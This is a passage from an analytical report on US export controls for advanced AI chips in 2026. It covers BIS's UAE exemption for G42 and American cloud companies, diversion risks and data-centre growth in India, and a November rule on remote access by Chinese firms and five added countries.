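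The eight American approvals automatically cover subsidiaries, but G42's entry mentions only G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that develops data centres, is not listed. The omission probably makes no difference if Khazna only provides the building and G42 owns the servers, but an exporter shipping to Khazna itself would be wise to ask BIS first.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list either. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. Morgan Lewis point out that this statement is not in the regulation itself, so MGX's suppliers still have to apply for each transaction.

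Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days. The committee that reviewed data centres under the 2024 programme also included the Defense and Energy departments, which have no formal role in this process. BIS says it will consider an applicant's ability to comply and its record, but it has not published a list of required security measures like the one in the Diffusion Rule. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* says few details of the process are available.

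### Three shipments to Abu Dhabi

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has an order for 125 servers containing 1,000 B200 chips. The chips are under US jurisdiction even though the servers never enter the United States.

If the customer is G42 and it will run the servers itself, the seller needs no licence. The seller can use a distributor that is not on the list, because the test applies only to the company that receives the servers and those that use them. This is a weakness, since intermediaries were central to several of the alleged smuggling schemes. If G42 later wanted to sell 20 of the servers to a start-up in Dubai, it would need a licence, because the start-up is not on the list. A customer who only rents access to the servers over a network probably doesn't count as an end user, because the EAR define an end user as someone who receives and uses the goods.

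If the customer is an unlisted cloud company in Dubai, the seller needs a licence, however good the company's security is. The company could apply to join the list, or the seller could apply for a licence for the order. The company could not avoid the rule by having the servers delivered to G42, because the end user would still be unlisted. A seller who knew about the arrangement would be breaking the law.

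A Microsoft subsidiary in Abu Dhabi could receive the same servers without a licence, and its approval has no end date. It could also use STA to bring in security equipment such as thermal cameras. But the recipient must be a subsidiary of one of the eight, so a minority investment like Microsoft's stake in G42 would not qualify. Cisco is a partner in Stargate UAE but is not one of the eight, so its local subsidiary would need a licence or a place on the list.

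### What G42 must do by April 2027

BIS writes in the rule's introduction that G42 and Core42 must reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. But the regulation itself ends their approval automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and does not mention becoming U.S. companies. Taken literally, this wording means G42 would need a notice from BIS even if it had met the condition. BIS could also extend the approval without any change to G42's ownership, so much depends on what the administration wants in April.

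Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean companies with headquarters in the United States, which is how BIS describes the eight American companies. Emirati officials have indicated a more demanding standard, saying that G42 plans to become a US company mostly owned by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

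The definition matters because G42 could register a company in Delaware within days, or move its head office, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, could stay in charge either way. American majority ownership would give US courts and regulators more power over the people making the decisions, but the UAE would give up control of a company that is building much of its national AI infrastructure.

G42 has made little visible progress. In early September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. They were also considering setting up a new company in the United States and had made no final decision, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 would not comment on the talks. Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that week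 that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from investors. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares but do not control G42, which has not announced a buyer for a majority stake.

The published regulation sets the deadline at 6 April 2027, but some law firms give the wrong date. Egan, Leiter and colleagues give 10 April in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, probably because they counted 270 days from the rule's publication on 14 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes the period as 270 days from the rule's filing for public inspection, which took place on 10 July and gives 6 April. Morgan Lewis give "270 days after April 6, 2027", which would be 1 January 2028, but this is evidently a slip, because they also say the 270 days run from July.

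### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) emphasises military ties. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, when India was the only other country with that status. BIS also credits the UAE with helping in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials went directly to the White House after the war began and pointed to the trade benefits India had gained as a defence partner.

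These are good reasons to sell the UAE drone parts, but they are weak evidence that a data centre in Abu Dhabi is secure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, raised much the same objection in comments to The Wall Street Journal.

BIS also gives economic reasons for the rule. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has reaffirmed its promise to match investment in its own AI infrastructure with investment in American data centres. BIS puts Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, but this seems to include money the UAE has only promised. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) describes a sum of that size as a pledge.

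The most relevant reason is the UAE's own system of trade controls, which BIS calls a regional leader. BIS says it keeps an export control officer in the country and works closely with local authorities. If that co-operation is good, BIS can investigate a suspicious shipment in the UAE more easily than in many other trading hubs. BIS published no figures on seizures, inspections or prosecutions that would let outsiders judge the co-operation.

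### What BIS gave up by dropping the licences

Licences let BIS approve chips in stages and attach conditions, as it did when it allowed G42 up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) notes that there is now no publicly stated limit on how many chips G42 can buy.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. The conditions on those earlier chips may have ended too, because the EAR generally release buyers from a licence's conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence. The article goes too far in suggesting that G42 can also use the rule to build data centres abroad, because the exemption covers deliveries in the UAE, and chips for a G42 site in another country would be subject to that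 country's rules.

Electricity will limit G42's purchases for now. The campus's first 200 megawatts can power roughly 100,000 chips, and much of the remaining capacity is years away. But the deadline gives G42 a reason to take delivery of extra chips before April and store them until it has power. Location checks could not cover the chips while they are in storage.

BIS expects the whole rule, including the parts on drones and satellites, to cut licence applications by only about 50 a year and save only $950. The main benefit is to buyers, who can avoid months of waiting and plan large projects with more confidence. G42 benefits less than Microsoft because it can't count on licence-free deliveries after April.

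Supporters reply that the named companies are the ones Washington knows best. G42 attributes its approval to years of engagement with several US administrations. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip designer Cerebras, which stands to sell more chips in the UAE, called it good policy to keep countries that support American values "within our technology ecosystem", according to The Edge Singapore. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

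This argument is fairly strong for the American cloud companies, because US courts can reach their head offices, executives and most of their assets. It is weaker for G42, at least until its ownership changes.

### The risk of Chinese access

Just Security's main concern is that Chinese companies could rent chips in the UAE. BIS had limited this through conditions in export licences, so dropping the licences removed those limits. BIS addressed part of the problem with its November rule on remote access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and had not yet returned.

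Senator Elizabeth Warren is also worried about chips physically leaving the country. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she calls the UAE a leading hub for illegally moving controlled goods to China and the Middle East, and says it is the only A:5 member outside all four international export-control regimes. The table in the rule confirms that the UAE is outside all four, since its only mark is in the A:5 column. India had joined three of the four when BIS put it in A:5.

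Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that the administration ignored warnings from career officials at the Commerce Department. Politico cites five people, including three former officials who knew of the staff's reports. With that many sources, it is likely that staff gave such warnings, but it is hard to know how specific they were without the documents.

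In a letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, what the UAE had changed to reduce the risk. They complained that the department had published no evidence that the UAE had ended its AI co-operation with China. The letter overstates the UAE's old status by linking groups D:3 and D:4 with arms embargoes, because the embargo group is D:5 and the UAE was not in it. But the representatives' basic complaint is reasonable, because BIS's explanation relies mostly on the UAE's commitments and its value as an ally.

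Emirati officials deny playing both sides. Their ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* that the country is "all in on American tech". Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised G42's monitoring plan, told Congress in February, five months before the rule, that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

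### The Trump family's business ties

In January 2025, days before Donald Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons helped found. The reported price was about $500 million. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cite reports that the Trump family received about $187 million from the deal. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren says the president alone received $263 million. World Liberty also issued the digital currency that MGX used to invest in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

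Warren calls the July rule a "corrupt deal". The White House denies any conflict of interest, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the response that Trump's assets are "in a trust managed by his children". The trust separates him from day-to-day management, but his family can still profit, and his sons are among the company's founders.

Other denials are narrower. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks say he did not answer the same question about Lutnick. Helberg said the critics are wrong to assume that the UAE got something it could not otherwise have had, because the administration wants to export AI chips anyway.

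The timing fits both Warren's accusation and the official explanation. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty purchase for its first licence under the new partnership, and got the broader exemption only after the UAE helped in a war. No public evidence shows that anyone traded chip approvals for the investment. Even so, the president's family gained financially from a man whose company then received unusually favourable treatment. An ordinary official with a similar interest would have had to stay out of the decision. The Senate Banking Committee could ask Lutnick about this if he appears on 17 December.

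### Safeguards that still apply

BIS warns that listed buyers are still subject to the end-user and end-use restrictions in Part 744 of the EAR. Sellers still need a licence to supply a company in the UAE whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. According to Covington, they may also need one if they know, or have reason to know, that the chips will train AI models on behalf of Chinese companies for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That condition is hard to enforce because a cloud customer is unlikely to reveal such a purpose.

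It is still illegal to help someone evade the rules or to sell chips while knowing a violation is about to happen. Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore strong warning signs. G42 would also need a licence to send its chips to China or to sell them to an unlisted company in the UAE. Part 744 and these other prohibitions also apply to the American companies.

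G42's own security system is also still running. In April 2026 the State Department tied the UAE's continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance" and praised the progress of G42's Regulated Technology Environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 has strong reasons to maintain the system, including its agreement with Microsoft and its need for a new approval in April. But the July rule does not require G42 to maintain it, so if G42 stopped sharing records, BIS might have no licence condition to enforce. BIS could still refuse to renew the approval, which would stop new licence-free deliveries but leave G42 with the chips it already had.

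## India: data centres, US chips and the risk of diversion

Indian companies can generally buy advanced AI chips without a US licence. In February 2026 Yotta, a data-centre company based in Mumbai, said it would install 20,736 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The purchase did not need BIS's permission, whereas G42 had waited months before BIS licensed it to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, which are chips of the same generation.

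This freedom suits India's plans for huge data centres, but it also means BIS knows much less about Indian buyers than about Emirati ones. The largest known diversion of AI servers through India was to Russia. There is little public evidence of chips going from India to China.

### Why most sales to India need no licence

India is not currently in any of the Bureau of Industry and Security's D country groups, nor is it one of the five countries that BIS added individually to the chip licence requirement in November 2026. Its buyers would therefore be exempt from the requirement even if India were not in group A:5. This is partly because BIS removed India from D:2, D:3 and D:4 in January 2011. If India were still in D:4, its buyers' exemption would depend entirely on its place in A:5.

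The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added India to A:5 in August 2018, making it the 37th country in the group, even though it was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement (which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods) in December 2017 and the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) a month later. The main benefit was wider use of Strategic Trade Authorization, the licence exception that only listed buyers can use in the UAE. BIS did not restrict AI chips until four years later, so they had nothing to do with the decision.

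Some transactions still need a licence:

- selling chips to a company in India whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country
- supplying a data centre in India that gives such companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power
- selling to a buyer on BIS's blacklist, or for a forbidden use such as missile work
- sending chips on from India to a country that needs a licence, such as China or Russia

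The requirement for Chinese-owned buyers applies everywhere outside the United States. But in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 limit on renting also applies if an Indian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

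### India's objections to the Diffusion Rule

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) suggests that India's history of nonalignment put it in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier despite its close ties with the United States. The rule put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen.

The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, expected little harm at first but warned that licensing could later delay or shrink data centres that needed hundreds of thousands of chips. This was a reasonable forecast, since the cap of about 50,000 H100s was several times the 10,000 chips that the Indian government had originally wanted for its own AI programme. But Harithas calculates that the cap would have covered only 13,192 GB300s through 2027, and Yotta's order alone is more than 50% larger than that. Yotta could have applied for a national approval with a much higher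 limit, but would have needed to meet the rule's security conditions and satisfy four US departments.

Harithas also predicted that countries in the middle tier might build their own AI systems to depend less on the US. Indian companies have instead ordered more American chips, but this is weak evidence against his prediction because BIS never enforced the restrictions.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This removed the practical problem for India, but the worldwide licence requirement was still in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*) in June 2026. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded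 that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

BIS would still have struggled to punish a seller for relying on BIS's own announcement, and the formal repeal in November 2026 settled the matter for new sales.

### The main data-centre projects

The table lists the largest plans, mostly as the companies and the government announced them. Only Yotta and the government have published chip numbers.

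| Project | Announced | Money pledged | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | October 2025 | $15 billion over five years | About 1 gigawatt |
| Microsoft, several sites | December 2025 | $17.5 billion over four years | Not published |
| Amazon, several sites | December 2025 | $35 billion by 2030, for all its Indian businesses | Not published |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | February 2026 | About $107 billion over seven years | Several gigawatts, with the first 120 megawatts due in late 2026 |
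| Adani, several sites | February 2026 | $100 billion by 2035 | 5 gigawatts |
| Tata, with OpenAI as a customer | February 2026 | Not published | 100 megawatts, with an option for 1 gigawatt |
| Yotta, mainly near Delhi | February 2026 | $2 billion | 20,736 Blackwell Ultra chips |
| IndiaAI Mission, government programme | March 2024 | About $1.2 billion | About 38,000 chips of several types |

The three American pledges add up to $67.5 billion. *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the broker ICICI Securities, gives a total of $80.5 billion, so it probably includes earlier or later pledges. Both totals overstate spending on AI, because Amazon's pledge also covers its shopping and delivery businesses.

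Much of India's data centre capacity is planned but not yet built. ICICI counts more than 10.5 gigawatts at the "land-banking stage", meaning developers have secured sites. That is twice the planned capacity of the UAE campus, but electricity is harder to get than land, and ICICI also warns of delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Reliance's first 120 megawatts could run about 60,000 of the newest chips, based on the Middle East Institute's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

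The Indian government offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, calls this exceptionally generous and notes that Indian states also offer concessions on land, power and duties. It finds that customers in India use far less computing power than the country already has, even at subsidised prices. Idle chips are a concern for export control as well as for investors, because an operator with idle servers has a reason to accept foreign customers with little vetting.

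Under its IndiaAI Mission, the government selects private companies to supply chips, which it does not own, and covers part of the rent for approved start-ups, universities and public bodies. These users pay less than a dollar an hour for each chip. The suppliers include Yotta, Tata Communications and E2E Networks, according to Patrika's *US Crackdown on Singapore, Malaysia After Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a Hindi report that draws on The Economic Times. Nvidia and other foreign companies make the chips, and Outlook India's *Nvidia Spy Row* (2026) describes developing Indian ones as a long-term challenge.

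### Who controls the chips at Google's and Yotta's sites

Google is building its campus in the port city of Visakhapatnam with help from AdaniConneX, a joint venture between the Indian company Adani and the American company EdgeConneX. The Indian telecoms company Airtel is providing network links. Google normally owns the computing equipment in its data centres and decides who may rent it, so it would lose its own property if a server disappeared from Visakhapatnam and has a good reason to watch the building.

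Google also uses processors it designs itself. One of them, Ironwood, performs about 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,900, slightly above the B200's. The same export rules apply to Ironwood, so Google can send it to India without a licence.

No public US rule requires guards, staff vetting or regular reports at Google's Visakhapatnam site. Under the Diffusion Rule, Google would have needed to meet a long list of such conditions and keep no more than 7% of its computing power in India. It must still screen customers for Chinese parent companies. Much of Washington's control over the site comes from US courts, which could punish Google for helping to evade the rules.

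Yotta belongs to the Hiranandani Group, an Indian property developer. Yotta is buying the Blackwell Ultra chips itself, but Nvidia has agreed to rent some of the capacity for its own cloud service in a four-year deal worth more than $1 billion. Nvidia can choose the customers for the capacity it rents. Yotta screens all other customers, except those the IndiaAI Mission has already approved.

Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency has required data centres and cloud companies to record each customer's verified name, purpose and ownership, and to keep the records for five years after the customer leaves. This helps companies detect hidden Chinese owners, which requires much the same information. The records are for Indian authorities, though, and BIS would have to ask for them.

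Nvidia may provide a further check. Its plan to make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence would probably cover Yotta, and Blackwell Ultra chips can send signed location reports. But Nvidia would be imposing this requirement as a supplier, so if it dropped the requirement, no US licence would oblige Yotta to keep reporting.

### What India and the United States have agreed

In February 2025, President Trump and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to draw up a roadmap for American AI infrastructure in India by the end of that year. The roadmap was to identify obstacles to financing, building and powering large data centres. The promise came before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule and did not mention an exemption for India.

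In a more specific joint statement on trade in February 2026, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other data-centre goods, and co-operate on export controls. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion worth of American goods over five years, including technology products. The statement set out a framework for a later agreement. It does not specify chip quantities or security standards, or promise licence-free access to chips, and it would not stop BIS from introducing a licence requirement for India.

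India also joined Pax Silica that month. This US-led group tries to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Patrika calls its founding document the San Francisco Declaration and presents India's signature as a reason for Washington to trust India. The declaration is political, and no court can enforce it. Singapore joined when the group began in December 2025, but 11 months later BIS still put it on the list of five diversion risks.

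### Servers sent from India to Russia

The clearest case of diversion through India involves Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. That is about $270,000 per server, a plausible price for a machine with eight H100s. If each server had eight chips, the shipments contained almost 8,900 chips, nearly a quarter of the number in the IndiaAI Mission.

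Trade records suggested that the servers had come to India from Malaysia. Shipping them to India required no US licence if the seller believed an Indian company would use them. Sending them on to Russia did require one, which BIS would almost certainly have refused. India's favourable status therefore made the shipment from Malaysia easy. The evidence of diversion came from customs data after the servers had left India.

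The US Treasury put sanctions on Shreya within days of the report, along with other Indian companies that it and the State Department accused of supplying Russia. India's foreign ministry responded that, as it understood the matter, the companies had not broken Indian law. It also said officials were working to make Indian companies more aware of export controls.

Shreya was part of a wider trade. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had reported that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. American and European officials estimated that Indian exports to Russia of items such as microchips and machine tools had reached $95 million in July 2024.

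Sanjay Kaushik, an Indian businessman, pleaded guilty in Oregon in 2025 to conspiring to send American aircraft navigation equipment to Russia. He had falsely told the supplier that it was for his own company in India. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege the same kind of false statement about the end user.

### What Indian export law covers

India has its own list of controlled exports, called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). The Directorate General of Foreign Trade, part of the commerce ministry, issues the licences. Most of the list's entries for electronics and computers follow those of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

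The United States introduced its categories for AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090, on its own, and they are not Wassenaar entries. An AI server therefore needs an Indian export licence only if it fits another entry on India's control list. The most likely is the entry for high-performance computers, which is based on speed at 64-bit calculations. A server with eight H100s is fast at those, but Nvidia cut most of that capability from Blackwell Ultra to improve its AI performance. India's list could therefore cover the older server but not the newer one, even though the newer one is much more powerful for AI.

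Indian law also lets officials stop exports of unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are for weapons of mass destruction, but that would rarely apply to servers for a commercial AI company in Shenzhen. Indian customs officers can act against false declarations, as Malaysian officers have done, but an exporter who truthfully declared an AI server bound for Hong Kong might break only American law.

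No SCOMET prosecution over AI chips is publicly known. India publishes little about how it enforces the list, so there may have been unreported investigations. However, the foreign ministry's defence of the sanctioned companies suggests that the main obstacle is the scope of the law, which more inspectors would not change.

### Evidence of chips reaching China

The best public evidence of diversion through India is the shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth $13.4 million in total, which is only about 400 chips across the three countries at $34,000 per chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations both centre on Southeast Asia.

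Smuggling through India may be less convenient. Since 2020 the Indian government has generally required approval for investment from countries that share a land border with India, so a Chinese company would find it harder to own a data centre there openly. Brokers with customers in China also have existing relationships with suppliers and freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

But investigators have had fewer chances to find smuggling in India. Sellers do not apply for licences for ordinary Indian customers, so BIS has no applications to compare with deliveries. Large AI data centres are also newer there. The Shreya case shows that an Indian intermediary could obtain more than a thousand servers and send them to Russia, and the same method could work for other countries. Known flows to China appear small, but the true amount is uncertain.

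### Whether customers are moving from Southeast Asia

The November 2026 rule gave Indian data centres an advantage over those in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where most non-American buyers now need a licence. Patrika says India is emerging as a trusted alternative and asks whether Reliance and Adani will benefit.

There is a lot of investment to compete for. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks, particularly in the state of Johor.

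But India can't easily take over the most important customers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power. The new limit on renting to them applies worldwide, and she notes that it is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. By Harithas's conversion, the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 200 GB300s, fewer than three full racks. A data centre in Mumbai would need the same permission as one in Johor to serve a large Chinese customer.

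American cloud companies have little reason to leave Malaysia either, because BIS exempted US-headquartered buyers from the new country requirement if their suppliers report the sales. India's best prospects are companies from other countries that wanted to rent or install chips in Southeast Asia and would rather avoid the licensing process. They may choose Japan or Australia instead, but India offers lower taxes and plenty of unused capacity.

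It is too early to see much movement from Malaysia to India, because the rule is less than a month old and a company that has bought land and signed a power contract in Johor will not abandon them quickly. Announcements of new Indian projects would be weak evidence of a shift, since all the plans in the table came before the rule. Contracts that move from Malaysia to India would be better evidence, but none has been reported so far.

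Some Chinese demand could move to India unlawfully. Customers that had rented openly in Malaysia may look for an operator that does not check who owns them, and India has many new operators with capacity to fill. BIS would have no licence file on most of these operators.

### Washington's leverage in India and the UAE

BIS can control the supply of chips to the UAE one buyer at a time. G42 needs a new approval by April 2027, and most other Emirati companies need a licence for each purchase. BIS can delay one company's chips, ask for more inspections or approve a smaller order, all without changing its policy towards the country.

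In India, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would usually have to introduce a restriction before it could offer to relax it. It can do this quickly, because the November rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. India's A:5 membership would not prevent any of this, as BIS showed when it moved the UAE into A:5 but kept the chip licence requirement for most buyers there.

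Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States, which makes it less useful. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised to invest tens of billions of dollars in India, though an exemption like the one in Malaysia could protect them. Washington also wants India's help in competing with China, and Rhodium Group calls the country central to the US strategy for exporting AI. A few hundred missing chips would probably not persuade an administration to impose restrictions on a country of 1.4 billion people. Indian officials know this, so they have less reason than Emirati officials to accept American inspectors or rewrite SCOMET.

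India still depends on American chips as much as the UAE does, and Nvidia can decide which Indian companies to supply. But Nvidia wants to sell chips, so its interests will not always match Washington's. The Chip Security Act would give BIS more information if Congress passes a version that requires location checks on chips sold to India.

For now, BIS's most practical tool is to blacklist individual companies. In February 2024 it blacklisted Si2 Microsystems, an electronics company in Bengaluru that it accused of supporting Russia's defence industry. Losing access to American chips would severely hurt a company like Yotta, which has committed $2 billion to them, but would matter much less to a small trading company that could reopen under another name.

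## The November 2026 rule on remote access and five more countries

On 31 May 2026, BIS told chip sellers that they needed a licence to supply any company that was headquartered in China or had a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was located. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips. On 19 November, BIS restricted such rentals with a rule on remote access, which also began requiring licences for most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

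### The headquarters requirement

The requirement in the May guidance was not new, but sellers had doubted it since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule a year earlier. According to the guidance, the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the strongest chips (3A090.a) into the section of the EAR that held its new worldwide licence requirement, while the requirement for weaker restricted chips stayed where it was. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could be sure that it needed a licence to sell the weaker chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not that it needed one to sell H100s or B200s.

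The number of chips companies exported that year is unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they had. It made no such promise to sellers and referred them to its voluntary self-disclosure process, in which companies report their own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. A company that sold servers to a Chinese subsidiary in late 2025 must therefore decide whether to report a sale it may have thought was legal.

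### Why Chinese companies could still rent

The headquarters requirement applies to companies that receive chips, but a company that rents computing power receives only the results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces the distinction to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Similarly, it did not consider it an export to let a foreigner use a program on an American server if that person could not download it or otherwise obtain the code.

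Those opinions long predate the chip controls. By the 2020s they meant that a developer in Beijing could train a model on H100s in Malaysia without anyone exporting anything to the developer. BIS could limit such rentals by attaching conditions to a data centre's own chip licence, but most operators in Southeast Asia did not need one.

BIS did not say how much computing power was involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk's estimate for legal renting is about 1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. Legal renting may therefore have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, though both estimates are very uncertain.

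*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presents the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The press release also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd because BIS normally writes its own regulations. BIS published the release days after Jensen Huang resigned over his relationship with Megaspeed's former owner, but did not name Megaspeed as a reason for the rule.

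### When renting needs a licence

BIS controls the chips and still does not treat renting computing power as an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

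The requirement also covers chips that are already installed. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that an operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese customers must itself get a licence. The bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the servers do not move.

The requirement applies only when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia from an operator that bought them there. BIS will also review applications case by case, while a Chinese subsidiary that wants to buy H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, so renting is still the easier legal route.

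#### The threshold

Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. That is about 758 H100s, which would fill about 95 servers and draw roughly 1 megawatt, including cooling. An operator using B200s would reach the threshold at about 333 chips.

A cluster of 758 H100s is useful but too small to train the largest models quickly. If the chips worked at 40% of their top 16-bit speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would perform:

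758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The Diffusion Rule's restriction on training started at 10²⁶ calculations, which would take the same cluster more than ten years. Unemployment Labs' estimates for five training runs of recent Chinese models average about 1,300 to 1,850 Blackwells each, or four to five and a half times the new threshold if the chips were B200s. An operator that rented out all the chips for one of those runs would now need a licence.

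A developer can't easily avoid the threshold by dividing a training run among several sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If an operator connects its sites so that they share work and copy data as a single system, BIS adds their computing power together.

Running a finished model is easier to split across data centres, since each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, or 7,000 in total. None of the operators would need a licence under this provision if they had no other Chinese customers. But replacing 1 million H100-equivalents this way would take more than 1,300 data centres, so the threshold still covers most of the trade if ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right.

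It is less clear whether BIS counts each Chinese customer separately. In one passage it refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, and in another to computing power for "companies". Morrison Foerster also use the plural. A cautious operator would add up the computing power it rents to all its Chinese customers, because two unrelated companies renting 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if counted together.

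#### The exemption for recommendation systems

BIS does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Malaysian project was installing about 36,000 Blackwells for the company, more than 100 times the threshold if they were B200s. The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. But customers often encrypt their work or refuse to let the operator inspect it.

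### The five countries

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, even if the buyer has no connection with China. Previously, a genuine Malaysian company could generally buy these chips without a licence.

BIS exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States from the licence requirement, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive servers without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor can't.

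The exclusion applies only to the country requirement. If Microsoft planned to rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to Alibaba, its supplier would still need a licence under the remote-access provision.

### Checking customers and reporting sales

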